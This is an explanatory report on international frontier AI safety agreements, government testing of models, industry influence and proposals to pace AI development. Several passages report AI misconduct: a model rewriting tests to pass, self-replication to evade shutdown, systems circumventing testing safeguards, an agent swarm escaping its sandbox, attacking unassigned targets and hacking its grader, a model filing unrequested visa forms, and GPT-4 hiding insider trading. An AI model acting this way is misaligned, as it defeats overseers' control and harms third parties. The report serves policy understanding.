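# International agreement on frontier AI safety and security, and how to prepare for risks that have not yet appeared

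## What is frontier AI safety, and why seek agreement on it across borders?

Frontier AI safety is the effort to prevent serious harm from the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each of these systems is built around a model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of data to produce text, computer code, images or actions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The companies that train these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers, or labs. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a joint statement by governments at the first AI safety summit, similarly defines frontier AI as general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of the day. It also includes narrower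 systems with comparably harmful capabilities.

A model that was at the frontier in November 2023 is far behind it three years later, so a rule about "frontier models" covers different systems each year unless its drafters set a fixed threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a score on a test.

International texts usually pair safety, which means preventing harm from an AI system's own behaviour or from how people use it, with security, which means protecting systems and society from attackers. If a thief copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model and allow anyone with enough hardware to run it, that is a security failure. It becomes a safety problem as well if the thief then strips out the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026), a report on expert discussions in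 February 2026, makes a similar distinction but adds that it is blurring, since the abilities that help defenders detect cyberattacks at scale also help attackers automate them.

People disagree about what "safety" means. In many technology and policy circles, it refers to severe risks from frontier models. Many participants in the discussions that Tewari and Hickok reported, particularly those from the Global South, used it primarily for harms already occurring, such as discriminatory systems and misinformation. Some feared that too much focus on frontier models would draw attention away from those harms. This disagreement explains some of the changes in emphasis between summits.

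### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm that people cause by using an AI system for attacks, for example on computer networks or with biological agents. In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union gave the example of a model that meaningfully helps a non-state group to develop, produce or acquire chemical or biological weapons. The example appears in one of the texts collected in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

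Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and it can occur without an attacker. For example, a programmer might ask a model to fix a program until it passes a set of tests, and the model might instead rewrite the tests so that any program passes. This is a nuisance in one small program, but the same tendency could be dangerous in a model that manages a hospital's computer network.

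Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The ministers at Seoul mentioned "autonomous replication", in which a model might, for instance, copy itself to outside servers without permission and keep running there after its operators have shut down the original. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but operators who can still switch off a misaligned model have not lost control of it.

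Governments and scientists group these risks differently. The governments at Bletchley separated misuse from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence that governments commissioned at Bletchley, puts loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability such as invented facts and faulty code, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*. The grouping matters in practice because testing whether a model makes mistakes is quite different from testing whether it will evade its overseers. By September 2026, some heads of government regarded evasion as more than a theoretical worry. They wrote in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that they had recently seen capable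 AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards".

### Reasons to act internationally

The most common argument for international agreement is that the harm crosses borders. A developer in one country can offer a model over the internet to users in most others, and pathogens and self-spreading computer programs can spread between countries. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on Government.nl, concludes from this that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. This matters most to small states. Singapore's minister Josephine Teo observed at a session in New Delhi in February 2026 that such states cannot dictate the rules for AI systems that originate elsewhere, according to a summary in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026).

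Most governments can regulate the sale of frontier models at home but have no authority over their training. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by a United Nations (UN) scientific panel that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries.

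Competition is another reason to seek agreement. A government that imposes costly tests on its own developers may fear that a laxer rival will overtake it. If every government reasons this way, all of them may end up with weaker rules than they would choose if they could rely on one another. The European Union's representative at a UN meeting in July 2026 warned of such a race to the bottom. Yet the same fear can keep a government away from any agreement. US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit of February 2025 that hasty legislation could kill AI, and presented the United States as determined to keep its lead. A common rule removes the fear only if each side can verify whether the other is complying. At the New Delhi session, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, instead saw the main danger in the labs' own "cut-throat race" towards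 superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

Governments also know less about frontier models than the companies do. A developer knows its training methods, its internal test results and the failures it corrected before release, while a government sees only what the company discloses and what its own testers can find in the time available. Even the US government, with most of the leading labs on its territory, relies on a voluntary scheme for early access. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give it up to 30 days with a new model before release. Governments without such labs have less to bargain with, and pooling test results is one way for them to catch up. Pooling is limited by what the companies themselves have found out, and the governments at Bletchley noted that the capabilities of these models are "not fully understood".

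These arguments support some kind of cooperation, but not necessarily a single set of global rules. Some experts whose views Tewari and Hickok recorded doubted that national norms should converge at all. They preferred stronger domestic rules with enough in common for countries to work together. Eileen Donahoe, a former US diplomat, told the New Delhi session that the current fragmented and insufficiently binding rules send mixed signals to developers and investors.

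### From Bletchley Park to the Dumfries House Principles

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the United Kingdom hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and limited attendance to about 100 people. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the resulting declaration. They acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", said that frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks.

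The Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 went into more detail and added innovation and inclusivity to safety as joint goals. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration. In a separate ministers' statement, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work out thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risk without safeguards. China attended but is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). Sixteen companies also made voluntary safety commitments.

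The ministers hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready for the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, but the Paris statement contains none. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. The priorities were access to AI, innovation, jobs and the environment. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries as signatories, including China, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, British officials found the statement too vague on global governance and too thin on national security, while the Americans reportedly objected to its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment. Dario Amodei, the chief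 executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The New Delhi summit followed in February 2026, the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). This time the United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed the text. *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (Free Press Journal, 2026) put the total at 91 countries and international organisations by 24 February. Endorsing the text required little. In *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), the participants mostly "take note of" schemes that they describe as voluntary, on subjects such as skills, energy efficiency and access to computing. The declaration mentions neither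 misuse nor loss of control. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of endorsements roughly tripled, partly because more participants were invited, while severe risk almost disappeared from the text.

Severe risk came back in the second half of 2026, mostly outside the summit series, in a crowded run of meetings and documents:

- **July:** The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, open to all 193 member states. In Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese proposal. The same month brought the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).
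- **September:** Leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reported. The UN Security Council met on AI on 23 September. Six US companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, a set of voluntary commitments that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe.
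- **November:** Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November.
- **December:** Several leading developers agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, which take their name from the Scottish house where King Charles III had convened the first talks, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### How strongly an agreement binds

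As of May 2026, Tewari and Hickok could find no comprehensive treaty on AI safety, no binding means of enforcement and no independent institution able to judge whether signatories keep their word. "Voluntary" is a coarse label, however, and covers promises of very different strength. A finer instrument comes from Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, a study of how far international arrangements resemble law. They measure three things:

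- **Obligation:** whether the parties legally owe what they have promised, so that a breach exposes them to claims under international law.
- **Precision:** whether the rules define unambiguously what the parties must, may or must not do.
- **Delegation:** whether the parties have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules.

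Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property ranks high on all three. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but delegates almost nothing. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise but explicitly not binding. Drafters can also weaken a duty inside a binding treaty by asking a party only to "endeavour" to do something, or by letting it withdraw when it decides that its supreme interests are in danger, as most arms control agreements do.

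An invented clause on reporting accidents shows how the measures work. A weak version might read, "Developers should endeavour, where appropriate, to inform the relevant authorities of serious incidents." A strong version might read, "Each party shall require every frontier developer in its territory to report to the Secretariat, within 72 hours of discovery, any event in which a model enters a computer system without authorisation. The Secretariat may inspect the developer's records. An arbitral panel shall decide disputes, and its decisions bind the parties." The two compare as follows, assuming the strong version is part of a treaty in force.

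| Measure | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | "Should endeavour": nobody owes a report | "Shall require": a state that fails to do so breaches the treaty |
| Precision | The developer decides what is "serious", "relevant" and "appropriate" | A described event, a named recipient and a 72-hour deadline |
| Delegation | None | The Secretariat inspects and the panel decides |

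Drafters can combine features of the weak and strong wordings. If they added a 72-hour deadline to the weak wording, a developer's promise would be fairly exact but not legally binding, much like the Helsinki accord. Without inspection and arbitration, the strong wording would resemble the test ban treaty, which is exact and binding but leaves the parties to judge their own conduct. Even the full strong wording is incomplete, because it does not define "frontier developer".

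Vague terms can be useful in an international agreement. The drafters of the European Economic Community's competition rules banned price-fixing by name, but they could not foresee every abuse, so they also wrote a general ban on agreements that distort competition and let a court apply it. Abbott and colleagues regard loose rules with a strong interpreter as a common and effective answer to uncertainty. Most international agreements have no such interpreter, so the parties can read vague terms in their own favour.

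The yardstick measures an agreement's legal form, not how much it demands or whether anyone complies. A treaty could be exact and enforceable yet require almost nothing, and a rule that companies "shall report" incidents will not by itself uncover one that a company has hidden. Abbott and colleagues also do not hold that more legalization is always better. Soft texts can shape expectations and prepare the way for harder ones. On the ozone layer, governments began in 1985 with a binding but mostly general convention and added the far more precise Montreal Protocol two years later.

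## How do AI companies and governments deal with each other?

Frontier developers and governments deal with each other mostly voluntarily. Officials can examine a model themselves through a few channels, but in the rest they learn only what the company chooses to tell them, however senior the participants are.

### Testing before release

A government gets its closest look at a frontier model when its own specialists test it before release. The AI Security Institute does this testing in Britain. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does it, as part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, around the time President Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI".

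Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the American centre in August 2024, and the centre later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

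Developers often give government testers a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testers learn little about a model's knowledge of nerve agents if it refuses every question about them, and an attacker may find a way around the refusals. Specialists from other agencies can help, and some of the work can be done in classified settings. The government learns early what a model can do, and the company gets its model tested by people who know about weapons and threats that it could not lawfully study in such detail itself.

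In June 2026, Trump created a second American route, a voluntary early-access scheme, by executive order (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order expressly creates no licence or permit.

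Outsiders can see very little of this scheme. When officials finalised the tests in August, they did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the results would be reported (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The NSA's deputy director wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participating companies (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

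The scheme could also miss dangerous models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for legislators, identifies three possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. It also mentions that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Companies deciding whether to volunteer therefore know that the government sometimes compels developers to act.

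Britain's access has proved fragile for a different reason. It depends on the goodwill of two companies and, behind them, of the American government, so it can be threatened even when the British institute has lost no skill or funding. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until American officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month. The administration had dropped its request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

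The American centre's problem is a lack of capacity. Congress gives it $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. In November the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the findings. Others think that working more closely with the White House could bring the centre more prominence and money.

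Companies also report accidents. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic had itself reported the episode to the government. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force then announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Governments can learn from incident reports about behaviour that no scheduled test would have covered, but only if the company notices the incident and decides to report it.

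### Calls and meetings with heads of government

On 28 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. He asked what they were seeing in their research, how much the pace of progress worried them and what governments should do, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered to have the AI Security Institute independently evaluate their models. He was due to call Sam Altman of OpenAI later.

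Two days later Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might be approaching the point of improving itself with little or no human involvement. He based this on conversations with the heads of the labs and with the institute. The institute had also sent him a letter on the growing risks, dated 29 November, which he had the institute publish. The prime minister got an early account of unpublished work from the executives, who were able to put their views to him just before he set out his plans for an international agreement. His office published the questions he had asked but not what Amodei and Hassabis told him, so readers can check his warning only against the institute's letter.

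Such meetings can also produce commitments. One in September, between Trump and the heads of the leading American companies, ended with the White House Accord, which he called "morally binding". Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented the companies as "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord is a one-page text agreed between leaders, which leaves a lot of room for both readings.

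### Drafting, hearings and private forums

Companies have more influence over the details when officials consult them on a draft. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 called for a code of practice to show developers of general-purpose models how to meet their legal duties. The European Commission's AI Office opened the drafting to nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups, and appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. The chairs issued three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took written comments on each, and delivered the final code in July 2025, about two months late.

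The developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave the companies privileged access while other participants had much less chance to speak. The Commission could answer that only the developers knew whether a proposed test was feasible. But it could not make them accept the result. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

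Testimony to a legislature contains less technical detail, but unlike a private call it leaves a public record, so anyone can compare what a company says at different times. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he favoured a new agency to license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. Legislators could not test either claim in a hearing, and each senator has only a few minutes for questions, which is seldom enough to examine a company's internal evidence closely.

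Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If one company finds a way around its own safeguards, it can warn rivals whose models may have the same weakness. The Forum also gives governments published guidance on testing and one place to consult several companies, but governments are not members, and the companies choose what to pass on. All six members in 2025 were American, so the exchange left out Chinese developers.

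Unofficial dialogues can reach people from those developers' countries. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese AI experts in Geneva twice during 2023, with the knowledge of the American, British and Chinese governments. Participants in such talks can try out ideas without committing anyone, and officials can learn where the other side might move, but nobody can hold a government or a company to what its people said. Unusually, the talks at Dumfries House led to published principles.

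### Lobbying and campaign money

Federal filings show that frontier AI developers have quickly increased their lobbying in Washington. OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic spent $280,000, $720,000 and about $3 million in the same years. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, though that covers lobbying for its whole business. The filings list the bills and subjects that lobbyists discussed, but lobbyists do not have to disclose which side they took.

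Campaign spending is larger. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes what it regards as excessive AI regulation, had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave in a personal capacity. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both figures predate most of the 2026 campaign. The money helps donors elect sympathetic legislators. Legislators learn mainly that a vote on AI may bring a well-funded opponent, which doesn't help them judge whether a model is safe.

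### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The disclosure of 5 December 2026 involved several of these channels at once and concerned a discovery that few outsiders could judge. During 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the companies had "promptly" reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

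The public learned of this in pieces. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published separate research on a theoretical attack against newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Outside cryptographers judged the attack impractical. On Wednesday the NSA cited private disclosures by AI companies and called for immediately speeding up the move to that newer encryption. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call. The same day, the NSA and two other US offices said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and even security experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

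The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in December that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms now in use. Britain therefore heard from the US government rather than from the company, whereas in model testing the British institute deals directly with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned no other government in their statement, and countries without a close intelligence relationship with the United States may have learned of the problem when everyone else did.

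On Saturday 5 December the two companies jointly confirmed the findings, and the White House circulated their statement alongside one from the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The companies wrote that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not name any algorithms, disclose their methods or give exact dates of discovery.

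The companies have a good case for keeping the methods secret. Security researchers commonly give the owner of a faulty program time to repair it before they publish. Here the repair means replacing cryptography across much of the internet, which takes years, and a published method would help attackers in the meantime. Withholding the dates is harder to justify on that ground, because a rough date would seem to help an attacker much less than a description of the method. Without the dates, outsiders cannot judge whether the companies reported to the government promptly. The companies gave no specific reason for withholding the dates.

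Outsiders therefore had only indirect evidence. Two competing companies had reached similar findings, a British agency had confirmed the discovery, and both companies were moving their own systems to the newer encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later. This evidence made a hoax or publicity stunt very unlikely, but a hospital or bank could not use it to work out which of its systems was most exposed. By contrast, cryptographers could read the papers on the 30 November research and judge it for themselves.

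### Do the companies shape the rules to suit themselves?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry repeatedly bends its regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The economist George Stigler described the classic mechanism in 1971. A favourable rule is worth a great deal to a few firms, which can afford to fight for it, while everyone else bears a small share of the cost and has little reason to organise. Dependence on the industry's knowledge adds to the effect, because officials who get most of their facts from the firms may come to see the problem as the firms do, even without a bribe or threat.

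Some critics accuse AI companies of capturing regulators to get weak rules, and others accuse them of doing so to get heavy rules, such as licences, that established firms can afford and newcomers cannot. Altman faced the second accusation in 2023 and the first in 2025. If any position a company takes can count as evidence of capture, the accusation doesn't help establish whether capture has happened. A fairer test is whether officials would have chosen a different rule if they had received the same facts from an independent source.

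Some of the evidence comes close to meeting that test. In 2023 TIME magazine obtained documents showing that OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk by default. The European Parliament later adopted wording similar to several of OpenAI's proposed changes. OpenAI still did not escape regulation, because the final AI Act placed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models. In 2024 Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems officials take up, and nine described information management. The interviews are good evidence of how influence works, but they cannot establish how often it changed a law.

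The executive order of June 2026 is a more recent but more doubtful example of industry capture. Trump was due to sign a stronger draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks, his former AI "czar", raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a client note from the lobbying firm BGR. Sacks is a technology investor, but he was also a presidential adviser with views of his own, and the administration had opposed strict AI rules from the start. The rejection may therefore reflect views the government already shared with the industry rather than capture.

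The American testing centre has a plainer conflict between its official duties. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists testing models for dangerous abilities alongside serving as industry's "primary point of contact" and guarding American technologies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. An alarming test result could strengthen the case for the foreign rules the same staff are supposed to resist.

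Other facts don't fit the charge well. The companies disagree about regulation, and their leaders' campaign money goes to opposing sides. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the testing centre more money and support. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before deployment, though also for "harmonized" rules, which would spare the company from having to satisfy many different ones. The White House has put pressure on the companies, telling them to withhold models from British testers and forcing Anthropic to withdraw a model.

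Defenders of close cooperation reply that governments cannot write workable rules without the firms' knowledge. This was true in the cryptography case, where officials could not have prepared for weaknesses they had not heard of. It also holds for the design of tests. In October 2026 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions built with the American centre to measure how far models help with work that could be used for good or harm. Scale tried it on about 30 frontier models and found that they answered most questions even when they had recognised a possible danger. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject and Scale supplied the capacity to build the test. Scale is not a neutral outsider, however, because Meta, which trains large models itself, bought 49% of it in 2025.

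Officials need facts from the companies, and they may need an engineer's opinion on whether a test will work, but they do not need the companies to choose the pass mark. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, made this distinction when he said that the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. A legislature could also require companies to hand over the facts, so that officials would not have to offer influence in return.

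### Proposed safeguards

In-house expertise is the most direct protection, because officials who can run their own tests do not have to rely on a company's claims. Burnham could compare the institute's letter with what the executives had told him, and his government's budget added £500 million for a package that includes frontier testing and cyber defence. But expert staff still need models to test, and an institute that relies on voluntary access has a reason to avoid offending the companies that grant it. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the British institute is on "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

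Independent evaluators could check both AI companies and the government. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. Liu would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and those run by MITRE, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for choosing "trusted partners". The extra step would take time, and the whole review can last at most 30 days.

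A more demanding plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would place examiners inside the companies, as the Pentagon stations inspectors in its contractors' factories. Government agencies would first publish a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. Examiners who work beside a company's staff every day might come to share their outlook, which is one way regulatory capture begins. The published scale would therefore matter as much as the examiners' access, because outsiders could use it to check the examiners' judgements.

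Publishing records of contacts between companies and officials is easier. Britain already publishes lists of ministers' meetings, and senior European Commission officials publish their meetings with lobbyists, but the entries often describe a long conversation in a few words. A fuller record would include the documents a company submitted and the changes it requested, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed. Readers could then compare the company's requests with the final rule. TIME was able to do this for OpenAI only because it obtained the company's papers.

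If other parties, such as academics, smaller firms and campaign groups, had seats, they could challenge a company's claim while officials were still drafting. The European code shows that a seat does not guarantee equal influence, because the developers also had their own workshops. Open working groups are unsuitable for some secrets. Nobody could have invited 1,000 people to discuss the cryptographic weaknesses, and the realistic choice in such cases is a small number of independent experts with security clearance.

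## What are the leading AI companies asking governments to agree?

During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI asked governments to regulate frontier AI more strictly. From September their leaders also asked for help in slowing the growth of AI capability, without halting development, so that safety work could keep up. They call this pacing, but they disagree about how to measure progress.

The first requests concerned testing. In June, Amodei wanted the US government to go beyond its voluntary early-access scheme and require tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted officials to have the power to stop a dangerous model. OpenAI had published its own framework eight days earlier. It included federal preemption, which would stop US states from setting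 their own rules in the same area. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the framework for specifying preemption far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors that everything else depended on.

### The employees' statement of July 2026

In July, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short public statement, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The number on the statement's page, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later reached 1,386. The signatories warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They also wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

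The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" that a slowdown would need, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself. That made the statement easier to sign, since someone who thinks pacing is premature can still want the tools ready. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who later co-founded a rival company, commented on the page that pacing "works only if it is done internationally" and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

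Executives went further in September. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that labs could not responsibly go on building bigger models at full speed "for much longer", because none knew well enough how to align and monitor such systems (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). He wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies (Mink, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*). In a separate post, he and Altman called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary (The Decoder, *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*).

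### Amodei's three steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay dated 12 September, sets out the most detailed plan. Its three steps need not happen strictly in order.

In the first step, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to this step at once. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. In the third, the United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible".

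Amodei gives two reasons for acting now. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with less and less human direction. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents attacked targets they had not been given and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, similarly misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

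He did not support the idea in 2023, when an open letter asked labs to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. He writes that it was unclear then what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the behaviour that researchers want to understand, so if companies had an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk.

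This account of 2023 is slightly oversimplified. In November of that year, the testing group Apollo Research reported that GPT-4, playing a stock trader in a simulation, had traded on inside information and then concealed this from its manager. Governments could also have used the time to build testing institutes and write rules, even without a deceptive model to study. Still, Amodei is right that researchers have much more to work on now, and an argument about what to do in 2026 does not depend on whether he was right in 2023.

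### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into an outline for US legislation covering companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, and also training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public were unacceptable.
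3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, who would judge whether its safeguards were adequate and worked as described.
4. A "speed limit" would impose a waiting period before a significantly more capable model could help to improve future frontier models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially.
5. Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not improved to match.

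The first two principles extend regulation to the period before a model's release, which release rules do not cover. A company can run a model internally for months before customers see it, and if the model is already helping to design its successor, a check at release comes too late.

The fourth principle is the newest. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March. With a 60-day wait, its engineers would have to keep using the previous model for capability research until 30 April. In the meantime, the company could still study the new model or use it to find security holes. Officials would have to decide what counts as "significantly" more capable, and where safety research ends and capability research begins. An engineer who makes training runs more reliable, for example, helps both.

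Amodei wants a federal law mainly to set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas. He also opposes giving companies that comply with it immunity from lawsuits, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic (2026) had taken the same position on liability in its June framework. This is some evidence against the suspicion that the company wants regulation to shield it, since it would still face state rules and claims for damages.

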